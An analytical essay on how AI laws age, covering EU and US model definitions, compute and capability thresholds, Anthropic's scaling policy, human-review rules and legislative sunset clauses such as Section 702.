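The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. The model must show "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of tasks. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data, but only as an example. A model trained in another way can still qualify.

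This wording should last, but it does not tell a developer where generality begins. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) suggests that the vagueness is probably deliberate, to leave room for new technology, and notes that it leaves companies uncertain. The Commission tried to reduce that uncertainty in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It said it would normally treat a model as general-purpose if the model meets two conditions:

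1. Its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
2. It can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The first condition developed from an explanatory note in the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters count as general. The Commission preferred training compute because it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it above the threshold. A test of a billion parameters would have included the first model and excluded the second.

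The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of its smaller examples, research models from universities and non-profits, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

Neither condition is conclusive. A system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify if it is unusually capable. These exceptions keep the proxy tied to generality, but a developer whose model is near the threshold still has to argue about whether it is general-purpose. The guidelines also do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

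President Biden's 2023 executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that, among other things, was trained on broad data, contained "at least tens of billions of parameters" and could perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security. A model had to meet every condition, so a dangerous model with 5 billion parameters would not have been covered. The order lasted only 15 months, too short to show how badly the parameter count would age. But the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's examples shows that developers can put a lot of training into a small model.

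California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It leaves out the parameter count and self-supervision, so it should last longer than the order's definition. But "designed for" could cause trouble, since a company might design a model to write software and find that it can also plan a chemistry experiment. The EU definition gives more weight to what a model can do than to what its developer intended. California also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which foundation models are frontier models, so the law needs both the definition and the threshold to keep working.

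### Modified models, cooperating models and models that keep learning

Any law that places duties on "a model" has to define when one model ends and another begins. If the original developer keeps working on a model, the European Commission treats everything after the start of the main pre-training run as the same model. The developer has to keep its documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, continue assessing risks.

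By contrast, a company that changes another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for others.

For the largest version of Llama 3.1, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and almost four times the figure that applies when a company doesn't know how much compute the original training used. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

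The one-third compute threshold is a poor guide to changes in safety. Someone can train a model to ignore its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it. The Commission wants to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the right aim here, but its threshold would miss such a change. Small modifications can also add up. If three companies in turn each modify a model using a fifth of its original compute, together they add 60% to its training compute, but none of them passes the threshold.

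Cooperating models are even harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains 200 small language models with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, for a total of 1.8 × 10^25. If the developer merges their parameters into one model, the guidelines count the total computation, which exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. If the models stay separate and pass work to one another, each falls below even the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model, though the group might be as capable as the merged model. The Commission reads "model" broadly and could argue that it covers the whole group, but a developer could reasonably say that it has built a system out of many models.

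The American definitions have the same weakness, because they too rest on the assumption that general ability sits inside one trained model. Under the 2023 order, 50 models with 2 billion parameters each would all have been too small to be covered, although together they have 100 billion. Under SB 53, models trained on narrow data might not count as foundation models, however general the system that connects them.

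A model that keeps learning after release causes different problems. The 2023 order's parameter count would not have reflected this learning, because a model can learn by adjusting the parameters it already has. SB 53 counts later training that the developer applies to a model, so enough of it could push the model over 10^26. Under the EU guidelines, developers should track training compute throughout a model's life. But the guidelines base the count on an explanatory note that refers to work done before deployment, so it is arguable whether learning during use counts.

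It also matters where the learning happens. The EU's rule works well if the developer updates one central model, because the same company stays responsible and doesn't have to start again with every update. But if each customer's copy learns from that customer's work, the copies will gradually diverge, and one might behave quite differently long before its extra training used a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission says control over a model's parameters may help decide who has modified it, but leaves this to case-by-case assessment.

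### Would technology-neutral rules last longer?

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to define its technical details. Wheeler would instead regulate how powerful companies behave, first by requiring them to give others fair access to essential inputs such as computing power and models. An expert agency would then oversee safety, civil rights and consumer protection. Wheeler also quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said there is "no AI exception to the laws on the books".

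For harms like fraud, this approach is convincing. A prosecutor who can prove that someone deceived a victim for money doesn't need to decide whether the software was a general-purpose model. Similarly, the "artificial voice" rule has lasted because it depends on what the person on the phone hears.

Rules about market power depend on technology more than Wheeler suggests. In 1996 the important bottleneck was the physical connection to a customer's home. Wheeler now identifies chips, cloud computing, models and applications as the layers where a few companies could shut out rivals. That is also a technical premise, and Wheeler notes signs that models are becoming a commodity as competition and open models reduce profit margins. If that continues, a duty to share access to models could protect competition that no longer needs help. The FCC's cap on cable companies failed in court after satellite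 television had weakened the bottleneck the cap was meant to address.

Jamison draws the opposite lesson from the same 1996 law, arguing that its detailed rules on sharing networks led to years of litigation, while its most successful parts simply removed barriers to competition. But that argument is about whether to regulate markets at all, so it does not help a legislature that has already decided to make AI developers test for dangerous capabilities.

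Such a legislature has to say who must do the testing before any harm occurs. A developer can obey a law against fraud without knowing how the law classifies its model, but to comply with a safety-reporting rule it has to know whether the rule covers it. Broad wording causes the most trouble here. Bennett Moses argues that people comply more readily with rules they can interpret without much expertise, and this applies to "significant generality" as much as to any older standard. The EU needed a compute figure to make the phrase usable, so its neutral definition moved the technical detail into guidelines. The advantage is that the Commission can revise its guidelines without a new law.

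Broad wording can also rest on an assumption that nobody notices until it fails. The old American evidence rule on business records named no machine but assumed that records had originals. The 2021 AI proposal assumed that systems had purposes, and the 1996 act assumed that carrying information was a separate business from processing it. When a drafter names a number generator, the dependence on one technology is at least easy to see.

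In 2021 the Supreme Court identified the words in the legal definition of an autodialer that excluded modern dialers, and five years later those words were still in the law. This example gives little support to the argument that specific terms are better because a visible failure will push lawmakers to act.

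## Rules tied to what AI can do today

Lawmakers can also base a rule on what AI can do, instead of how much computation went into a model or how engineers built it. A fixed capability threshold covers any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Lawmakers who set one assume that testers can tell when a model has that ability. A relative threshold covers models that match the best of their time, which lawmakers assume are the dangerous ones. Other rules require a person to check an AI system's decisions, usually because lawmakers believe that checking improves the decisions. Progress in AI undermines each of these assumptions in a different way.

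### Fixed thresholds and worn-out tests

A fixed threshold can stay relevant if it names a specific danger. A weapon that could start a pandemic will be as deadly in 2030 as it is now, so lawmakers don't have to keep moving the threshold as they would with 10^25 FLOP. But developers can't test whether a model has crossed it by letting a novice build a real weapon. They use exam questions and practice tasks as proxies instead, and these become outdated much sooner than the threshold does.

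Suppose a company gives its models 100 questions about handling viruses. A model that gets 20 right probably can't help a novice much, so the low score is good evidence that it is below the threshold. Even a score of 98 doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it might be able to guide someone through the work or might only be good at answering questions. The next model may be far more capable and also get 98. Researchers call this saturation, and at that point the test can no longer rule out the danger.

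A rule tied to a score on a general AI test can become outdated within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A law covering every model that scored above 80% would have covered none in March. Whether it covered Astra in November would have depended on which setup the drafters meant.

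A benchmark can also fail before any model reaches the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real problems in software projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A regulator therefore couldn't tell whether a score was too high or too low.

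Multiple-choice medical exams also can no longer measure improvement in AI models because the models now get nearly every question right, according to Peter Brodeur, who co-led an April 2026 study of AI diagnosis (Scientific Frontline, *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases*, 2026).

### How one company writes its thresholds

If tests change this fast, it makes sense to keep them out of the rule, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does. The policy is voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like it served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU laws on frontier models.

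The version in force since July 2026 contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

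A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date lets testers count the total gain since 2023, which could be enormous even if each new model adds only a little. If testers instead compared each new model with the tools already on sale, every model might add too little to count as significant help.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company dropped this approach in October 2024 because such tests could miss new risks, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The policy no longer lists the tests, so staff have to argue from the best evidence available at the time.

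The drawback is uncertainty, since Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it decides for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold. It recommends that third parties eventually judge developers' arguments about risk across the industry. A legislature that copied the wording would need outside reviewers from the start, because a company with a product to release has an obvious interest in the outcome.

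Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves, in at least five of the eight revisions it made to the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first version required stronger safeguards for models capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. The company had misjudged which abilities were dangerous, and any legislature that lists dangerous abilities in a law could make the same mistake, even if the technology doesn't change.

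The hardest threshold to define has been the one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at twice the fastest rate that developers sustained without much help from AI. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed brings two years' progress, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. It remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

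Four months later Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's filing of 10 November based the decision on expected future models and the general pace of progress, not on anything current models had done. According to a safety document dated the previous day, the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration. Acting on a forecast is sensible if the aim is to prepare early, but a forecast would be a weak basis for a fine because an outsider has no test result to check.

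The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed as well. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated the measures it would take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. This argument is about competition, so it would matter less for a law that bound every developer.

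### The most advanced models of the day

Under the definition in *AI Act Documents*, the EU's AI Act measures "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models rather than a dated baseline. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge points out that the phrase "most advanced models" is deliberately broad to allow for change.

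Regulators who want to apply the definition directly need a way to rank models. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, proposes combining scores from a varied set of existing tests. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that reduces many scores to a few scales that capture most of the differences between models. This is more robust than relying on one test, but the set would still need harder tests as models reached top scores on the old ones.

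Even if regulators could rank models perfectly, a rule that covers only the most advanced ones could stop covering a dangerous model as newer models overtake it. Suppose regulators use a scale on which the best model gains 14 points a year, about as fast as Epoch AI's capability index has risen since late 2024, and count any model within 10 points of the leader as one of the most advanced. A developer releases a model that ties for the lead at 150 points and can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A year later, the leader scores 164 and the cut-off is 154. The older model dropped out of the category after about nine months, although it can still do everything it could do at release and more people may have access to it.

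The compute presumption can delay this. If the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train the model, the model stays in the category until the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. That gets easier every year as rivals build better models, because the developer has to show only that its own no longer matches the best. According to Technology's Legal Edge, showing that safety measures have reduced the risk is not enough.

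Defenders of the Act can reply that the Commission may designate individual models. Article 51 of the adopted text (EU, 2024) lets it do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The Commission can consider factors such as a model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. This would keep some older models, especially popular ones, under the stricter duties.

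The reply is weaker than it looks, because Article 51 requires a designated model to have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities, so the model must still be compared with the best models. A model with millions of users could qualify through its impact, but a dangerous model that few people use is harder to fit into the wording. The Commission could reasonably argue that the ability to help cause a pandemic is enough impact, but a developer could contest that reading. The Act also lets a developer ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

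Like a compute threshold that rises with the largest models, a relative definition is better for finding unknown dangers than for controlling known ones. A model that could help a novice make a weapon in 2026 should still count as dangerous in 2029, however capable its successors are.

### Does a human check improve the decision?

Some rules allow organisations to use AI but require a person to supervise it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in education, hiring and law enforcement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August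 2026 as the original date for enforcing most of these duties. When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by their face, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers keep using software to review requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that judgment, after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor.

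Both rules rest partly on the premise that a competent person will catch the machine's mistakes. Medicine now offers some of the best evidence on how people and machines compare. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, which gives the relevant facts at the start, the exercises require a doctor or an AI system to choose what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model supplies information from the case file on request.

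MAI-DxO uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to plan these steps, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The system diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. General physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

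The journal's very hard cases make the gap between the system and doctors look larger than it would be in practice. A generalist would often send a patient with such unusual and confusing symptoms to a specialist, but Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians and included no specialist teams. The emergency results are harder to dismiss. But every case was a simulation, so the study could not measure whether patients did better. Microsoft plans a trial at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and doctors will assess them independently.

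Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, cautioned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make real-time decisions.

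Another study suggests that doctors may still add something in differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 29 standard cases to 21 models. All of the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at differential diagnosis, Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports. A doctor who notices a missing possibility early can order a test for it.

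None of these studies directly tests the premise of a human-review rule. They compare a machine with a doctor, but the rule depends on whether a machine with a reviewer does better than the machine alone. Suppose the machine is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct answers. The final accuracy is then:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

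The review helps only if *c* divided by *w* is greater than *a* divided by (1 − *a*).

| Machine's accuracy | How many times larger *c* must be than *w* for review to help |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 83% | 4.9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

At 83% accuracy, the machine gets 830 of every 1,000 cases right and 170 wrong. A doctor who corrects 30% of the mistakes fixes 51 cases. If the doctor also overturns 10% of the correct answers, 83 more cases end up wrong, and accuracy falls to 79.8%. As the machine improves, an equally skilled doctor has fewer mistakes to find and more correct answers to spoil.

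Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI outperformed people. The experiments covered many kinds of task, so they don't settle how well a physician would review an insurer's software, but they give good reason not to assume that adding a person must help.

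Lawmakers could respond by requiring human review only for the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong. If the machine is right in 60% of those cases, reviewers need only correct its mistakes at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they spoil its correct answers to improve accuracy. This works only if the machine reliably flags its doubtful cases, which regulators would also have to test.

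### Reasons for review that do not depend on accuracy

People also defend human review for reasons that don't depend on how accurately the software diagnoses, such as accountability. A physician who refuses a treatment can lose their licence and can explain the refusal under oath. But accountability only requires that someone with real power over the outcome answer for it. A law could achieve this by making the insurer liable for whatever its software does, without having a doctor repeat every decision. A reviewer who has a minute for each case takes the blame but has little control over the outcome.

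The right to contest a decision is a stronger reason for keeping a human involved. When a company makes certain significant decisions by software alone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the person affected the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to challenge the result. A system that is right 99% of the time is still wrong about 10,000 people in every million, and some of them will know something that was missing from the file. Another AI system might decide their appeals as accurately as a human would, but that would not satisfy someone who thinks people are owed a hearing from another person, and better technology cannot settle that disagreement.

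Insurers' incentives provide another reason for SB 1120, one that would hold even if their software never misread a medical record. An insurer usually saves money when it refuses to cover treatment, and it could set accurate software to reject every borderline request. Requiring a physician's judgement slows down mass refusals and involves someone with professional duties to patients, though the protection is limited if the insurer employs that physician.

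These reasons alone would be enough to keep the GDPR's right to contest a decision intact. The powers in Article 14 of the AI Act to override a system and shut it down would also survive, because a machine that is excellent on average can still fail badly after a cyberattack or in a situation its developers never foresaw. The expectation that overseers will catch routine errors would not survive if overseers introduced more errors than they removed. The two-person check on face matches is also vulnerable, since its main purpose is to prevent misidentification. Lawmakers might keep it to limit how readily officials stop people, but they would have to defend it on that ground.

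SB 1120 would survive in a narrower form. Patients could keep the right to appeal to a physician who can reverse a refusal and must answer for the result. The requirement that a professional make every initial refusal would be harder to defend if trials showed that it led to worse care. Microsoft's study does not show this, because it tested whether a system could diagnose a disease, while the California law concerns whether a patient needs a treatment.

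## Sunset clauses

Under American road rules, a long-haul driver who stops on the road must set out warning triangles near the truck. The rule was written for trucks with drivers, so a company that runs driverless ones might have to pay someone to sit in the cab in case of a breakdown. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier uses this example, taken from the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, to argue for sunset clauses. If the rule had had an end date, its supporters would have had to defend it again once driverless trucks appeared.

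### How an end date shifts power

A permanent law stays in force until lawmakers repeal it, while a law with a sunset clause ends unless lawmakers renew it. In the US, both repeal and renewal require a bill that passes the House and the Senate, with either the president's signature or large enough majorities to override a veto. Suppose the House wants to end a surveillance power that the Senate and the president want to keep. The House can't repeal a permanent power on its own, but if the power has a sunset clause, the House can let it expire by not passing a renewal.

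According to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Elbridge Gerry argued during a debate about import duties in the first Congress that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal. James Madison's proposal to include an end date won.

Anyone who can block a renewal can demand changes in return for letting it through. The end date also helps the law's sponsors, because doubtful colleagues are more willing to vote for a law that will expire automatically. Frazier warns that sponsors may win over opponents by promising a careful review that never takes place.

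Legislatures can set end dates for statutes, agencies or individual regulations. Texas reviews its agencies on a rotating schedule. As the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) explains, each agency first evaluates itself, then the staff of a special commission examine its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. When a regulation expires, the agency that wrote it often decides whether to renew it, so opponents in the legislature gain much less bargaining power.

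### Arguments for and against

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this in the *Federalist Papers* because it would force Congress "to deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot". Each vote would also give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

Gersen adds that lawmakers know least about a new risk when they first legislate on it, and they may be acting during a public scare. A second vote, after the alarm has faded, lets them use what they have learned. Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognised risks, though a permanent law is better if lawmakers are likely to get it right the first time.

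A temporary law is usually easier to pass, and its opponents have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year if it will end in the third. But to keep it in force, its supporters have to spend time and political effort getting it through the legislature again. Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws clearly take more effort from lawmakers overall. When a law has a ten-year term, everyone behaves for most of the decade as if it were permanent.

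An end date also changes the incentive to lobby. Suppose a rule is worth $10 million a year to a company, which values each year's gain at 90% of the gain from the year before. Gersen's formula for the present value of a law gives these figures:

| Length of the rule | Value to the company today |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $27 million |
| 10 years | $65 million |
| Permanent | $100 million |

A company should spend less to obtain a three-year rule than a permanent one. But it has to seek renewal every three years, and lawmakers can ask for its support each time. Gersen points out that several short deals may be worth more to legislators than one long deal. Since the late 1970s, Congress has periodically renewed a package of temporary tax provisions known as "extenders".

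Businesses also complain that they can't plan around a law that may disappear. Frazier accepts that a vague clause leaves companies unsure how far to adjust their operations, and recommends that legislators state in advance what evidence would justify renewal. Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar who wrote *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), argues that temporary laws are compatible with legal certainty if lawmakers plan the end date and the evaluation properly. Her argument is persuasive for a rule whose premise is likely to fail, because a permanent rule of that kind is not very predictable either. Officials may stop enforcing it, or a court may reinterpret it.

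### A ban that lapsed and a moratorium that stayed

In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on making and selling certain semi-automatic guns and new magazines that held more than ten rounds. The law named some guns and covered others by their features, such as a folding stock combined with a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed enough of the listed features to sell very similar rifles legally.

Researchers re-examined the facts before the ban expired. A 2004 study for the US Justice Department, led by the criminologist Christopher Koper, found that renewing the ban would probably have at most a small effect on gun violence, partly because people could still buy and sell the many large magazines made before 1994. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to another gun bill, but then rejected the whole bill. Congress let the ban lapse that September, despite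 proposals to make it permanent.

The evidence does not seem to have decided the outcome. The study's disappointing result was a reason for opponents to end the ban, but also for supporters to write a better one, since weak legal triggers and old magazines explained part of it. Congress would have had to pass a new law to fix those flaws. Instead, the whole ban expired, including the limit on magazines, which did not depend on how a gun looked.

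By contrast, a temporary ban on internet access taxes became permanent. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, to protect a young industry. Congress renewed the ban in 2001, and by 2003, Gersen notes, Senator Frank Lautenberg was calling the law "supposedly temporary". Congress renewed it again in 2004 and 2007, and after some shorter extensions made it permanent in 2016 as part of a trade enforcement law.

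Congress did update one technical premise when it renewed the moratorium in 2004. The original definition of internet access dated from 1998, when most people still used dial-up connections, and it worked badly for broadband over telephone lines, so Congress changed it. Congress scrutinized the justification for the moratorium much less. By 2016 some of the most valuable companies in the world were internet companies, and the industry was no longer young. Someone could still defend the moratorium as a way to keep internet access cheap, but a different argument persuaded Congress in 1998.

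### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American communications companies. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, so the agencies don't need a separate order for each target. The law's technical premise is that many foreigners' messages pass through equipment in the United States.

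The surveillance power in Section 702 of FISA has always been temporary. Congress first passed a 180-day version in August 2007, which expired the following February, and enacted Section 702 itself in July 2008. Every renewal since has set a new end date, and Congress has changed the law mainly when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

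The 2024 renewal shows that an end date can give lawmakers a reason to update a technical definition, but they can still draft the new one badly. The old definition applied mainly to companies that carried or stored communications. Congress extended it to other service providers with access to the equipment used to do so, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. The change was reportedly meant to reach data centres, though the government has not formally confirmed this. Critics said the new wording could also cover ordinary businesses such as landlords, and a later attempt to clarify it failed.

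That renewal lasted only two years, so Congress had to judge 56 changes soon after making them. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics couldn't agree on what the changes had achieved. Agencies may search the collected messages for information about Americans without a warrant. The official count of such searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But the FBI had used a filtering tool whose searches it did not count. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said the reforms had had "a dramatic effect" but acknowledged that data on the filter were missing. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which wants a warrant requirement, said of the law's benefits, "I don't think we know."

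Section 702 was due for renewal by 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal, so Congress extended the power for ten days, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The next day Congress extended the power again, to 12 June. On 11 June the House failed to pass another extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June.

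The surveillance continued anyway. The court had reportedly approved the programme for another year in March, and existing orders stay valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally have to persuade a court that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Officials estimated the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, so individual orders could replace only a small part of it.

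This arrangement gave Congress nine more months to decide, but it also let members leave town without facing the consequences. In November, supporters of the power hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before the newly elected Congress took over, because he expected it to insist on "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups objected that lawmakers would be renewing the power without proper debate. By early December, Congress had not restored the power.

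Section 702 is the best evidence here that end dates make lawmakers pay attention. It is much weaker evidence that end dates improve lawmakers' decisions, because the 2026 outcome depended on a divided House and a series of deadlines, and the data that might have settled the dispute did not exist. A renewal also doesn't always involve a fresh look at the facts. When Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act in 2006, for example, it left the outdated formula unchanged.

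### Regulations that expire by default

In January 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term, the US health department adopted a rule that would have put end dates on most of its roughly 18,000 regulations. Each would have expired unless the department assessed it in time, within five years for most of the older regulations and every ten years after that. The department argued that it had neglected its legal duty to review regulations that affect small businesses, and that only the threat of expiry would make it do the work.

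Under the rule, a useful regulation on food or medicines could lapse simply because nobody had reviewed it. A California county and several health and environmental groups sued before the rule took effect. The Biden administration postponed it twice and withdrew it in May 2022, partly because it thought the original estimate had understated the work the reviews would take. The rule never led officials to re-examine the facts behind any regulation.

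Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order on energy that told agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to add end dates to many of their regulations. Existing regulations would expire a year after the end-date provision took effect, and new ones within five years. An agency could extend a regulation for up to five years at a time after asking the public about its costs and benefits. In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued a rule to add such dates to some of its regulations.

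A one-year deadline for many old regulations looks more like a way to remove them than to find out which are out of date. An agency normally has to explain why it is repealing a regulation, and courts can check whether it looked at the evidence, as they did when they struck down the cap on cable companies. If a regulation lapses because an agency did nothing, the agency may never explain what changed.

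*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes a narrower scheme for regulations with large economic effects. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, would periodically compare an agency's predicted costs and benefits with the actual ones. Manns suggests starting with a pilot study. The scheme deals better with the health department's problem because it covers fewer regulations and has them reviewed by people who did not write them.

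### What happened in the states

Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and about half the states soon had some version. Campaigners thought that state governments had accumulated agencies nobody needed, and that regular deadlines would get rid of them.

Early results of sunset laws were disappointing. Guido Calabresi, who proposed giving judges more power over outdated statutes, wrote in 1982 that states had used these laws to abolish only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. Agencies and legislative committees also had to spend a lot of time preparing reviews. A study of Tennessee by William Lyons and Patricia Freeman found that legislators reviewed agencies more, though this does not necessarily make agencies better. Another study, described in the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*, found that legislatures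 could use the reviews to limit a governor's influence over state agencies, which has little to do with finding outdated facts.

By the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with performance audits. Still, a 2010 table reproduced by the Mercatus Center lists 33 states with some form of sunset review, although review was discretionary in some of them. Florida dropped its sunset law in 2011.

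The strongest claim in favour of these laws comes from a 2025 paper by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. It uses state data from 1963 to 2022, according to *New Research*, an announcement from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute reports that, on average, states that adopted sunset provisions had real GDP per person about 27% (roughly $9,000) higher within ten years.

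An increase of 27% over ten years adds about 2.4 percentage points to growth each year. American GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, so a sunset law would have more than doubled a state's normal growth rate. According to the summary, the gains also tend to taper off after about five years. If most of the increase came in those five years, the extra growth would have been close to five percentage points a year. Reviewing state agencies and licensing boards seems very unlikely to have such a large effect.

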